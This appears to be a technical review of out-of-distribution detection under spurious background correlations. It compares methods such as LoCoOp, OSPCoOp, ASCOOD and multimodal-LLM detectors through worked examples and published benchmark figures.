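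If a detector finds each part with probability 0.9 in known objects and 0.3 in unknown ones, one part separates the two groups' average scores by 1.3 standard deviations, and four independent parts separate them by 2.6. But a lake in the image might make the detector report a beak, webbed feet and wet feathers together, even when they are absent. If each pair of parts has a correlation of 0.5, four parts separate the averages by only 1.7 standard deviations. Blurring the surroundings is meant to remove this shared influence. On a subset of 54 ImageNet classes, Liu and colleagues found that the part scores were noticeably worse without blurring.

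CoOD's closest test of a spurious feature was to tell the language model to include at least one rare or spurious part for each class. On the same 54 classes, AUROC fell by only 0.1 points and FPR95 rose by 0.6. This shows that CoOD tolerates a few bad names in its list, but not how it performs when the test images share a background with a known class.

CoOD's activation map could be a weak point under spurious correlations. It marks the pixels that support the name "waterbird", and in a picture of a boat on a lake, those pixels may be the water. CoOD would then zoom in on the spurious feature and blur the boat. The full method is also slow, processing 1.5 images per second compared with 89 for MCM.

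### Encoding the object without its background

Cutting the object out of the image before encoding it removes the lake more directly. In the two-measurement example, this sets every background measurement to 0. All waterbirds then lie at (0.5, 0) and the boat at (0, 0), so the boat is 0.5 from the nearest class mean and every duck is at distance 0, whatever the correlation rate. These distances are the same as with SPROD's group prototypes, but this method needs no minority-group images, so it also works when r is 1.

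*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea for classification with a method called OCCAM. A segmentation model outlines everything in the image. For each outline, OCCAM replaces the surroundings with grey, crops the picture and encodes the result. It then selects one outline as the foreground object and classifies only that.

The encoders included SigLIP, a contrastive vision-language model, and several data sets had spurious backgrounds, including Waterbirds, UrbanCars and CounterAnimal. But every test image belonged to a known class. With masks, accuracy reached 100% in some settings on UrbanCars and was close to 100% on Waterbirds. On ImageNet-D, which puts objects on unusual backgrounds, SigLIP labelled 78.5% of the images correctly with masks from a segmentation model and 71.5% with masks from an older approach that learns to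 separate objects inside the network.

These numbers depend on choosing the right outline, which Rubinstein and colleagues describe as the part that remains hard. One of their two selection rules picks the outline that gives the correct label the highest probability. Because this rule requires the correct label, they use it to measure the quality of the masked representations and do not propose it for practical use. The other rule uses the entropy of several models' predictions, a measure of their uncertainty.

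For OOD detection, the choice is harder still, because none of the outlines in an OOD image contains a known object. Suppose a detector encodes the boat and the lake separately and keeps whichever gives the more certain prediction. The boat may match "waterbird" and "landbird" about equally badly, while the lake clearly matches "waterbird" better. The detector would then keep the lake and mask out the boat, which is the only evidence that the image is OOD.

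A selection rule that does not use the known classes would avoid this. For example, the rule could pick the largest outlined object that is not part of the scenery. It would pick the boat, and the boat's distance from masked birds could then flag it as unknown. But the same rule might pick a rock over a small duck next to it, and the detector would reject the duck.

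## Training and adapting on correlated data

Tuning on labelled photographs rewards every feature that predicts the label, which can include the background. A detector can therefore come to rely on the background even if its encoder's vectors barely depend on it.

### How a training step picks up the lake

In the earlier example with two measurements, waterbirds lie at (0.5, 1) on water and (0.5, −1) on land, and landbirds have −0.5 in place of 0.5. Suppose that the class vectors start with no background component, and that every image gets a probability of 50% for each class. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a training step changes the vector of class k in proportion to

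$$\sum_i \left(\mathbf{1}[y_i = k] - p_{ik}\right) v_i$$

where v_i is the vector of image i, y_i its label, and p_ik the probability it gets for class k. The bracket 1[y_i = k] is 1 for images of class k and 0 for all others.

Each waterbird image pulls the "waterbird" class vector towards itself, and each landbird image pushes it away. With equal numbers of both, the step points along (0.5, 0) at r = 0.5 and along (0.5, 0.8) at r = 0.9, where the first coordinate represents the bird and the second the background. In the second case, the class vector gains more of the background than of the bird, even though the encoder hasn't changed.

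Later steps undo part of this, because the ducks in the wood now get a low probability for their own class, so each affects the update more than a duck on the lake does. But a small training set may contain no ducks in the wood. In a random draw of 16 waterbirds from a large collection with r = 0.9, the chance that all of them are on water is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%. With four birds the chance is 66%, and with one it is 90%. Few-shot tuning typically uses 1 to 16 images per class, so the correlation in its training set can be perfect even when the correlation in the full collection is not.

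### Fine-tuned and frozen encoders compared

In the Waterbirds experiments of Zohrabi and colleagues, fine-tuning a ResNet-50 or ResNet-18 image classifier generally worsened detection of spurious OOD images at both r = 0.5 and r = 0.9. Fine-tuning hurt feature-based scores more than output-based ones.

The correlation can't be the only cause, since the background carries no information about the label at r = 0.5. A likely second cause is that training on only two classes weakens the features that distinguish a bird from an empty shore. Feature-based scores use distances that depend on those features, which would explain why they degraded more.

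Two results on CLIP agree with this, though neither comes from as well controlled a comparison. In the 2022 experiments of Ming and colleagues, CLIP's FPR95 on Waterbirds was far higher after fine-tuning than with class names alone, but the detection score also differed. Xu, Xiang and Liang (2025), in *Overcoming Shortcut Problem in VLM for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested a range of methods on ImageNet photographs with the known object removed. Most did worse than untuned CLIP with MCM or GL-MCM, a score that adds the best match of any single patch to the MCM score. Xu and colleagues suspect that tuning many parameters brings shortcuts back. These photographs have no set correlation rate, so the result doesn't show how the damage depends on r.

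### Breaking the link between background and label

To break the link between a spurious feature and the label, Zhang and Ranganath's 2023 method reweights the training images so that background and label become independent. It also penalises features that still depend on the background, both overall and within each class.

At r = 0.9, weighting majority-group birds by 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and minority-group birds by 0.5/0.1 = 5 gives the two groups equal influence. This moves the class means in the two-measurement example from (0.5, 0.8) and (−0.5, −0.8) to (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0). The results in the table use a softmax of the negative squared distances, as in the earlier comparison of distances and probabilities. The last column gives the results if the penalty removes the background measurement completely.

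| Image | Top probability, unweighted | Top probability, reweighted | Distance to nearest mean, reweighted | Distance, background removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on a lake | 99% | 73% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Duck in a wood | 90% | 73% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Boat on a lake | 96% | 50% | 1.12 | 0.50 |

Reweighting alone corrects the probabilities, because water no longer makes either class more likely. It improves the distances much less, leaving the boat only slightly farther away than the ducks. The penalty matters more for the distances because it removes the background variation that obscures the absence of a bird.

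In this example, the penalty helps with spurious OOD images but can make non-spurious ones harder to detect. Suppose a picture of an office has no core feature of either bird and an unusual background, which puts it at (0, 3). After reweighting alone, its distance is 3.04, so it is easy to flag. Without the background measurement, its distance drops to 0.50, the same as the boat's. A real encoder, however, would usually have other measurements that distinguish an office from a bird.

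Zhang and Ranganath reported improvements for both output-based and feature-based scores in image classifiers. Their approach requires knowing the spurious feature and having minority-group images to reweight, so it cannot be applied at r = 1, where there are no such images. In the Waterbirds training set of Zohrabi and colleagues, the smallest group has 111 images, and reweighting would give each of them, including any that are mislabelled, nine times the influence of a majority-group image.

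### Tuning the prompt

Most work on adapting CLIP for OOD detection keeps both encoders frozen and learns the prompt from labelled images. The basic method, CoOp, learns 16 prompt vectors that all classes share, which limits how freely each class vector can change.

Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *LoCoOp*, argued that this training moves the class vectors towards the backgrounds in the labelled images as well as the objects. Their remedy uses the vectors that CLIP produces for individual patches, 196 of them per image in CLIP-B/16:

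1. Compute class probabilities for each patch, just as for a whole image.
2. Rank the classes for each patch. If the image's true class is not among the top K, treat the patch as background.
3. Train the prompt so that the background patches give nearly uniform class probabilities.

The loss for the third step uses entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. With two classes, probabilities of 90% and 10% have an entropy of 0.33, and equal probabilities have 0.69. If J is the set of background patches, p_j the probabilities for patch j and H the entropy, training minimises

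$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CoOp}} - \lambda\; \underset{j \in J}{\text{mean}}\; H(p_j)$$

with λ = 0.25 and, for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, K = 200.

High entropy only makes the background patches equally similar to every class name, although Miyai and colleagues say it makes them dissimilar to every class name. For example, a patch of water with a cosine of 0.30 to both "waterbird" and "landbird" has maximum entropy. Equal similarity is enough for MCM, which depends on differences between the cosines, but a score based on the largest cosine could still be high for an image of an empty lake.

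#### Where LoCoOp helps

These are FPR95 figures for CLIP-B/16 with the GL-MCM score. ImageNet-1k supplies the known classes, and the tests don't control a spurious correlation.

| Method | Training images per class | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0 | 15.18% | 30.42% | 38.85% | 57.93% |
| CoOp | 1 | 21.30% | 31.66% | 40.44% | 52.93% |
| LoCoOp | 1 | 24.61% | 25.62% | 34.00% | 49.86% |
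| CoOp | 16 | 14.60% | 28.48% | 36.49% | 43.13% |
| LoCoOp | 16 | 16.05% | 23.44% | 32.87% | 42.28% |

LoCoOp improved on CoOp mainly for SUN and Places, whose images are scenes, like the backgrounds LoCoOp trains on. On iNaturalist, where the OOD images show unfamiliar species, it did slightly worse than CoOp in both settings and never beat the untuned model. LoCoOp may therefore not help detect the boat, which is an unfamiliar object in a familiar scene.

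LoCoOp also reduced accuracy on the known classes from 72.1% to 71.7%. Miyai and colleagues suggest that grass helps to identify some dogs, so a prompt that ignores grass loses a useful clue. The drop is too small to prove this, but one would expect removing a spurious feature to cause this kind of loss.

Prompt tuning clearly helps where CLIP's class names work badly. On RESISC45 satellite images, Xu and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 64.55% for untuned CLIP-B/32 and 30.45% for CoOp, again without a controlled correlation.

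#### The patches it leaves alone

The ranking rule depends on the same similarities that may already contain the shortcut. Suppose a system knows ten classes, K is 2, and a training photograph shows a duck on a lake:

| Patch | Rank of "waterbird" | Treated as | Effect on the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck's body | 1 | Object | None |
| Water | 2 | Object | None |
| Sky | 6 | Background | Pushed towards uniform |
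| Wooden jetty | 8 | Background | Pushed towards uniform |

The method removes the harmless sky but keeps the water, because water matches "waterbird" well. The actual Waterbirds task has only two classes, so K = 1 is the only value that separates patches by rank. A patch then counts as background only if it matches the wrong bird better than the right one. This would select trees behind a waterbird but miss the lake.

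LoCoOp can also mistake part of the object for background. A patch of a waterbird's back may match "landbird" better than "waterbird", and LoCoOp would then train the prompt to ignore that part of the bird. On ImageNet, treating every patch as background (K = 0) made detection worse in all settings. Values of K between 200 and 980 worked about equally well, even though K = 980 selects only about one patch per image. The method therefore doesn't need to find most of the background to improve results on ordinary tests, but those tests don't check whether it finds the part correlated with the class.

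### OSPCoOp and images without their objects

Xu and colleagues replaced the ranking rule with a mask, so that the decision about what counts as background no longer depends on CLIP's similarities. Their method, OSPCoOp, also tunes only the text prompt. It prepares its training data as follows:

1. A segmentation model, Grounded SAM, marks the known object in each labelled image.
2. An inpainting model, LaMa, fills the marked area with plausible background, so a duck on a lake becomes an empty lake.
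3. A filter based on CLIP's responses discards images that still seem to contain the object. At the chosen setting, it removes half of them.
4. Further outliers repeat a small piece of the object across the whole image, which keeps its texture but destroys its shape.

Training then combines the ordinary CoOp loss with two entropy terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CoOp}} - \lambda_r\; \underset{j \notin M}{\text{mean}}\; H(p_j) - \lambda_g\; H(p_{\text{out}})$$

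M is the set of patches that the mask marks as showing the object, and p_out denotes the class probabilities for a whole generated outlier. The weights λ_r and λ_g are 1.5 and 0.5. In the photograph of the duck, the water lies outside the mask, so the first entropy term applies to the water patches even if they match "waterbird" perfectly.

An optional step pastes known objects onto new backgrounds. It never uses a background from the object's own class, and pasted images make up at most a fifth of the training data. This weakens the correlation directly, much as reweighting does, but needs no minority-group images, so it would work at r = 1. The benefit was small on the ordinary ImageNet tests, where inpainted backgrounds lowered average FPR95 from 27.73% to 26.65% with one image per class and from 27.60% to 27.43% with eight.

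#### Which part does the work

With 16 images per class and the GL-MCM score, Xu and colleagues report the following FPR95 figures for CLIP-B/16 on the same four tests:

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 29.23% | 35.74% | 43.81% | 47.54% | 39.08% |
| LoCoOp | 17.07% | 25.19% | 32.74% | 38.46% | 28.37% |
| OSPCoOp | 15.25% | 18.26% | 25.74% | 41.26% | 25.13% |

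OSPCoOp improves on LoCoOp by about seven points on each of the two scene collections and two points on iNaturalist, but does three points worse on Textures. LoCoOp is the better baseline here because its average is close to the 28.66% that Miyai and colleagues published. They reported an average of 30.67% for CoOp, far below the 39.08% above. Xu and colleagues' ablation gives 32.78% for OSPCoOp without its two entropy terms, which they describe as equivalent to CoOp.

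In that ablation, the term for background patches alone lowered FPR95 from 32.78% to 28.45%, the term for whole outlier images alone lowered it to 25.35%, and the two together lowered it to 25.13%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from training on the outlier images, which do not contain the object. Replacing the masks with LoCoOp's ranking rule raised FPR95 only to 26.41%.

That small difference may understate the value of the masks. They should matter most when the background matches the class, as water does for waterbirds. An average over 1,000 ImageNet classes would hide an effect confined to a few of them. Running both versions on Waterbirds at several values of r would test this.

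The choice of which parameters to tune made a larger difference. Tuning the text prompt alone gave an average FPR95 of 25.13%, compared with 32.70% for a small trainable module after the image encoder and 36.03% for learned vectors inside the encoder. Xu and colleagues attribute the worse results to overfitting in the image encoder. This fits the pattern in the Waterbirds experiments on ResNets, although Xu and colleagues' tests don't involve a known spurious feature.

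#### The ImageNet-Bg test

Xu and colleagues made the 48,285 images of ImageNet-Bg by removing the known object from ImageNet validation images and filling the gap. A detector should flag all of them as out-of-distribution. Some still contain traces of the object or look unnatural, so a filtered version, ImageNet-Bg(S), keeps 24,863 images.

The filter removes images that CLIP still matches to the class. Some of these contain leftover parts of the object, but others are clean backgrounds that CLIP strongly associates with the class, and these would be the best test of whether it relies on a shortcut. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reporting results both with and without the filter. OSPCoOp's training filter may similarly remove the most useful outliers to train on, such as an empty lake that CLIP strongly associates with "waterbird".

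ImageNet-Bg also favours OSPCoOp, because the same object-removal procedure produced both its training outliers and the test images. Its prompts could therefore learn to respond to traces of inpainting, which methods not trained on such images could not do. The poor results of other tuned methods against untuned CLIP are more informative, provided those methods were not trained on inpainted images.

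Like Waterbirds, ImageNet-Bg doesn't replace the missing object with an unfamiliar one. Xu and colleagues' tests on small sets of similar ImageNet classes are closer to the boat example because they include unfamiliar objects, but they don't control the background. OSPCoOp had an FPR95 of 5.40% with ten known classes and 20 unknown ones, and 5.23% with the two sets swapped. Ming and colleagues' 2022 figures for untuned CLIP with MCM were 5.00% and 12.91%. Xu and colleagues took LoCoOp's figures, 28.20% and 34.40%, from another paper. If the set-ups match, LoCoOp's tuning made CLIP much worse at rejecting similar new objects, while OSPCoOp's tuning did not.

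### Weighted patches and separate subspaces

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background*, object that LoCoOp treats all background patches alike. Grass often appears behind dogs and aeroplanes rarely do, so their method, FoBoR, puts more weight on grass when it trains on pictures of dogs. The weight of patch i is

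$$w_i = \text{sigmoid}(\eta \cdot p \cdot r_i)$$

where p is the probability of the correct class for the whole image and η a scaling factor. In this formula, r_i is not a correlation rate but the attention between the patch and CLIP's representation of the whole image.

Attention within one photograph only indirectly measures how often dogs and grass occur together. A striking object in the background could attract attention even if it appears in only one training image. The formula also prevents any patch from counting more than twice as much as another, because none of its three factors is negative and so every weight lies between 0.5 and 1.

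FoBoR still uses LoCoOp's ranking rule to separate object from background, so water that matches "waterbird" counts as part of the object and the weighting never applies to it. A second component addresses misleading object patches, such as a husky's ears, which resemble a wolf's. It finds the patches that best match an easily confused class and trains the prompt to be uncertain between that class and the true one. For a duck on a lake, those would be the patches that look most like a landbird, which are unlikely to include the lake.

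*Prompt Optimization Meets Subspace Representation Learning for Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) introduces SubCoOp, which projects the features of known objects onto the subspace spanned by the learned prompt vectors and pushes irrelevant features into the orthogonal subspace. The paper reports better detection than earlier methods on ordinary ImageNet tests, with no loss of accuracy on the known classes. Under a spurious correlation, the result would depend on which of the two subspaces contains the features of the correlated background, such as water.

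### Outliers made from the training images

Training on outliers helps against a spurious correlation only if the outliers share the spurious feature. *ID like Prompt Learning for Few Shot Out of Distribution Detection* (2024) builds difficult outliers from the few labelled images, while *Synthesizing Near Boundary OOD Samples for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) generates them with large pre-trained models and uses them to fine-tune CLIP. Both aim for images close to the known classes, but such images don't necessarily keep the background and leave out the object.

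ASCOOD, the method in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, pursues that second aim without masks or inpainting, using an image classifier. For each training image x, it computes how the logit z_c of the correct class responds to every pixel value, keeps the largest responses and adds them to the image:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, G, \qquad G = \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x}$$

A small α makes the classifier more certain of the class, while a large α destroys the pixels that matter most, ideally those of the bird, and leaves the lake almost intact. The altered image can still have a high logit for "waterbird", which makes it a difficult outlier. Training then teaches the classifier to predict the correct label for x and uniform probabilities for x′. It also standardises the features to a fixed scale to limit overconfidence.

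In tests on closely related cars, adding the gradient worked much better than subtracting it, with an FPR95 of 40.76% against 60.20%. Subtraction damages the same pixels but lowers the logit, so the resulting outliers are too easy.

The ASCOOD results cover two spurious-OOD tests, CelebA and Waterbirds, both with a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. By FPR95, the strongest competing method is CIDER on CelebA and Relation on Waterbirds. "Outlier exposure" means training on photographs from another collection as outliers.

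| Method | Waterbirds, AUROC | Waterbirds, FPR95 | CelebA, AUROC | CelebA, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 77.18% | 60.41% | 82.53% | 56.00% |
| Relation | 88.35% | 31.71% | 81.78% | 62.19% |
| CIDER | 84.61% | 49.34% | 85.35% | 50.38% |
| Outlier exposure | 92.63% | 33.26% | 70.24% | 100.00% |
| ASCOOD | 97.48% | 11.37% | 86.50% | 42.62% |

ASCOOD provides the clearest evidence in this group of methods that training can reduce errors under a spurious correlation. Its accuracy on the known classes hardly changed, at 93.59% on Waterbirds compared with 93.72% after ordinary training. Fine-tuning may not be necessary, though, because SPROD had an AUROC of 98.3% on Waterbirds with a frozen ResNet-18. That is slightly above ASCOOD's AUROC, but the two figures come from different papers and may not use the same images or correlation rate.

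The method's weakness is that it uses the classifier's own gradient to find the pixels that matter. If the classifier already relies on the water, the gradient is largest there. Adding the gradient to the image would damage the lake but leave the duck intact, and training would then teach the classifier to be uncertain about a duck. The paper warns that early outliers may be poor because the classifier hasn't yet learned the classes. A spurious correlation could prolong this problem, since a classifier can reach a low training loss by using the background. The Waterbirds result suggests that this didn't happen on a large scale there, perhaps because ImageNet pre-training had already given the network good features for birds.

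### Attributes and second objects

| Method | What it needs besides class labels | When it can act on a spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting with a penalty | The spurious feature of each training image | When minority-group images exist |
| LoCoOp and FoBoR | A suitable K | When the feature's patches match other classes better |
| OSPCoOp | A mask of the object | When the feature lies outside the mask |
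| ASCOOD | A rough share of pixels that show the object | When the classifier relies mostly on the object |
| SPROD, with a frozen encoder | Nothing | When minority-group images get the wrong label |

Reweighting does not depend on where in the image the spurious feature is. It can use gender as easily as background, if someone has recorded it. The other training methods in the table have to find the feature within the image, and ASCOOD's results suggest that this is harder for an attribute such as gender than for a background. Compared with maximum softmax probability, ASCOOD lowered FPR95 by 49 points on Waterbirds and by 13 on CelebA. Some of that gap may come from CelebA's label errors or the difficulty of its test. Outlier exposure did well on Waterbirds, but on CelebA it accepted every bald man as in-distribution, which is less surprising if its outliers contained no faces.

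In *Black Sheep in the Herd*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) found that vision-language models tuned on a few images also rely too heavily on a few attributes that occur with a class but aren't part of it, such as a computer mouse in images of laptops. In most of the benchmarks they examined, more than half of the images contain such attributes. Accuracy was lower on a test set they built without these attributes, and their training method narrowed the gap by up to about six points. The study tested classification, so it doesn't measure how often an attribute alone leads a detector to accept an unknown object.

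*Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) can in principle handle any feature that a user can name or illustrate. It gathers images that contain the suspected spurious feature and, at test time, tunes the prompt until the model's predictions for them are uniform. For detection, a user could collect pictures of empty lakes for the bird task or men's faces for the hair task. But pictures of men's faces usually include hair, so making the predictions for them uniform would also suppress the core feature.

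When the spurious feature is a second object, a mask should work if it covers only the known object. In UrbanCars, the object beside the car lies outside a mask of the car, so OSPCoOp would treat it as background along with the street. LoCoOp's ranking rule might not classify it as background, because a model trained on correlated data may match the second object to the correct type of car. A chest tube in an X-ray is more difficult because it can lie across the lung and therefore inside any mask of the lung.

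For images of faces, the result depends on what the user asks the segmentation model to mark. If the user asks for a person, the mask covers the face and hair, so every visible sign of gender is treated as part of the object. A mask for hair alone leaves out the face, and filling the masked area with skin would make a grey-haired man look similar to the bald men in the CelebA test.

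## Multimodal language models as anomaly detectors

The simplest way to turn a multimodal language model into a detector is to ask it whether the image shows a known class. For the bird task, the question could be "Is there a waterbird or a landbird in the image?", and the detector flags the image if the answer is no. The model can therefore answer correctly for an image of a boat, whereas a softmax over the two class names has to divide all the probability between them.

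A bare yes or no leaves nothing to set a threshold on. If the user can read the model's logits for the words "yes" and "no", a and b, their difference gives a score:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(a - b))}$$

In an invented example, the difference is 4 for the duck on the lake, 1.5 for the duck in the wood and 1 for the boat. The corresponding scores are 98%, 82% and 73%. The model answers yes to all three, but a threshold of 80% accepts both ducks and flags the boat.

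With a long list of known classes, a detector may need a separate question for each class, and each question adds a chance of error. If the model wrongly answers yes to 0.5% of questions about absent objects, and its errors are independent, then 100 questions produce at least one false yes for 39% of OOD images.

The language model can also propose names for objects that might turn up, and a contrastive model then uses these names as negative labels.

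### Proposing names for unknown classes

*Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) introduced a method of this kind, EOE, in which the language model sees only text. Given the class "horse", for example, the prompt asks for categories that look similar but belong to a different group. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Also You Need*, added images. (They are a different team from the one behind OSPCoOp.) Their method, MM-OOD, mainly uses LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023. When the user expects anomalies that resemble the known classes, it works as follows:

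1. For each known class, it averages the CLIP vectors of the available images and picks the image closest to the average.
2. It shows LLaVA this image with the class name and asks for similar-looking categories from other groups. The prompt includes sample answers, such as "red panda" for a husky.
3. CLIP compares each new image with the K known names and the L proposed ones.

Showing LLaVA an image from a known class worked badly for anomalies unlike the known classes, because LLaVA proposed names too close to that image. MM-OOD therefore groups the known classes into broad categories and uses a text-only prompt to ask for an unrelated category. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then generates a picture of that category, which LLaVA is given when it proposes the final names.

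Both versions use the same score, where p_i is the softmax probability of name i among all K + L names and β is 0.25:

$$S(x) = \max_{i \le K} p_i - \beta \max_{K < k \le K+L} p_k$$

With the cosines from the earlier NegLabel example, a temperature of 1 and "boat" as the only proposed name, the duck scores 0.268 and the boat 0.239. At r = 0.9, the picture of a typical waterbird would probably show water, which might lead LLaVA to propose "boat". It might equally propose "lake", which would lower the score of a small duck on a wide lake. The experiments use only ordinary test sets, so they don't show which names LLaVA would propose in this setting.

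These are FPR95 figures for two small sets of similar ImageNet classes:

| Names given to CLIP | ImageNet-10 known, ImageNet-20 OOD | ImageNet-20 known, ImageNet-10 OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Known classes only (MCM) | 5.72% | 9.05% |
| Known classes and EOE's proposals | 7.01% | 6.37% |
| Known classes and MM-OOD's proposals | 3.84% | 5.18% |
| Known classes and the true OOD names | 0.20% | 0.20% |

The images seem to help here, though the right names would help much more, as the last row shows. With very different OOD images, there was little room for improvement. Averaged over four sets of known classes (birds, cars, food and pets), FPR95 was 1.43% for MM-OOD, 1.65% for EOE, and 1.59% for MaxLogit, a CLIP score that uses no proposed names. (The paper's text gives 4.33% for MM-OOD, but that figure is for iNaturalist alone.) On the bird species of CUB-200, random words from WordNet did nearly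 as well as LLaVA's proposals, with 4.30% against 3.90%.

On ImageNet-1K, the best version of MM-OOD had an FPR95 of 57.34%, about one percentage point better than EOE. Papers that tested MCM with the same size of CLIP on the same four OOD collections report 38% to 44%. The proposed names therefore seem to have made detection worse, although Xu and colleagues present the result as evidence that the method scales.

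The user also has to know in advance which kind of anomaly to expect. If this is unknown, the paper suggests mixing names from both versions in equal parts.

### The usual cue without the object

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe et al., 2025) measures how often models report an absent object when its usual surroundings are present. This tests spurious OOD through questions, each about one known class. For a fire hydrant, GPT-4 suggests things that often appear near hydrants, such as a road. An object detector, OWLv2, then finds the images in which each suggested cue is clearest and those in which it is absent. The model being tested answers three differently worded questions about whether each image contains a hydrant.

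The procedure covers all four kinds of image defined in this report. The table gives the share of "yes" answers on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Qwen3.5 dates from February 2026 and the other models from 2024.

| Model | Object with cue | Object without cue | Cue without object | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
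| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

The cue made false "yes" answers roughly 5 to 20 times as common. On 100 ImageNet classes, rates rose from 0.2–1.9% to 5.2–18.8%. The paper describes the ImageNet increase as at least 18-fold, but Qwen3.5's rate rose about tenfold, from 1.9% to 18.8%.

These rates are close to a worst case, because the procedure tests many cues for each class and reports the one with the largest effect. It chooses the cue separately for each model and for present and absent objects. Hosseini and colleagues therefore warn against using the rates to rank models. Every model still reported the object far more often when it appeared without its cue than when only the cue appeared, so the background usually didn't outweigh the object.

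#### Landbirds on water

An appendix to the same paper comes closer to the boat example than the usual Waterbirds test does. It asks models whether an image contains a waterbird, after a list of the kinds of bird that count as one. If "waterbird" is the only known class, then a landbird on water is an unknown object on a familiar background. These are the shares of "yes" answers, calculated from the published accuracies:

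| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (probably Qwen2-VL) | 94.6% | 81.4% | 36.0% | 4.0% |
| LLaVA | 59.3% | 13.2% | 22.6% | 0.2% |
| Llama | 94.3% | 79.9% | 61.0% | 29.1% |

Water raised the rate of false "yes" answers by 22 to 32 points. LLaVA accepted more landbirds on water than waterbirds on land, the error that the shortcut argument predicts. These models had not been trained for the task on bird photographs with a chosen r, so the association must come from their earlier training or from the word "waterbird". Hosseini and colleagues add that pasted images may cause errors for reasons unrelated to the background. A landbird also resembles a waterbird more than a boat does, so a boat might be easier to reject.

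#### Where the false answers come from

Part of the problem seems to lie in the image encoder. Hosseini and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the encoder's vectors, without a language model, and these recognised objects about 6 points less often when the cue was missing. The full Qwen2-VL model showed nearly the same gap on those classes. However, a linear classifier can learn the correlation from its own training images, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the encoder.

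Another experiment deleted the patches showing the object before the encoder processed them. On COCO, Qwen2-VL still answered yes for 35.3% of these images when the cue was present and 15.1% when it was absent. The shape of the gap may reveal the object, which would inflate both rates. Qwen2-VL also answered yes for 5.5% of completely black images, where nothing in the image could have prompted that answer.

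### Errors found in ordinary questions

Unlike SpurLens, which starts from a list of suspected cues, *Escaping the SpuriVerse* starts from a model's mistakes. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then flagged 1,717 of these errors as possibly explained by a spurious feature, and human reviewers agreed with 194 of those flags.

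For each of the 194 cases, Stable Diffusion made ten images with the suspected feature and ten without, all with the same correct answer. The researchers kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for at least one of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max. That filter is fairly loose. If a feature has no effect and a model gets half of all images right, its accuracy will still drop by at least three images in ten about 13% of the time by chance. With three independent models, the chance that at least one shows such a drop is about 35%, so some of the 124 may be false alarms.

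The 15 models tested date from 2023 to spring 2025. On the 124 original questions, none beat the 40.7% expected from guessing. GPT-4o got 15.3%, but the questions came from its own errors, so its score was bound to be low. The synthetic images with the spurious feature are a fairer test. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest on them, at 51.5%, compared with 82.0% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks.

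These questions always include a correct answer, so no model had to reject an unknown object. They also cover more than backgrounds. In the largest category (37% of cases), the model answered about the most prominent thing in the picture instead of the thing in the question.

The researchers then fine-tuned two models on some of the correlations and tested them on others:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-11B, new correlations | Llama-3.2-11B, ordinary questions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, new correlations | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary questions |
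|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original questions | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic images with the feature | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Synthetic images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on some correlations clearly helped with unseen ones. The paper suggests that the models learned a general skill of looking past shortcuts. They may also have learned a cruder habit of avoiding the most tempting answer, which is usually wrong in the synthetic training set. That habit would hurt on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right, and the losses of 14 to 17 points fit this explanation. A detector with the same habit could reject ordinary images, such as ducks on lakes.

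### What counts as OOD when nobody knows the training data

A common definition calls an image OOD if its class was absent from the training data. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *OODBench* that this definition does not work for multimodal language models. Developers often keep the pre-training data secret, and a web-scale collection has no fixed list of classes, so nobody can verify that a model has never seen a particular kind of object. Using extremely rare objects instead would make the test unrealistic.

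One proposal is to call an object OOD if the model has learned its link to the image only weakly. This covers objects that are incidental to the scene and objects in an unusual form. Two contrastive models, CLIP and BLIP-2, score each annotated object in an image. An object becomes a candidate if its name scores below 0.05 or another name scores higher. A candidate counts as hard if both models select it and as simple if only one does.

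Every OOD case in OODBench contains the object, so the right answer to "Does this image contain a [class]?" is yes. This report counts such images as ID, and a detector should accept them. OODBench measures whether a model misses objects that are present, such as a pedestrian at the edge of a street scene, not whether it would accept a boat as a bird.

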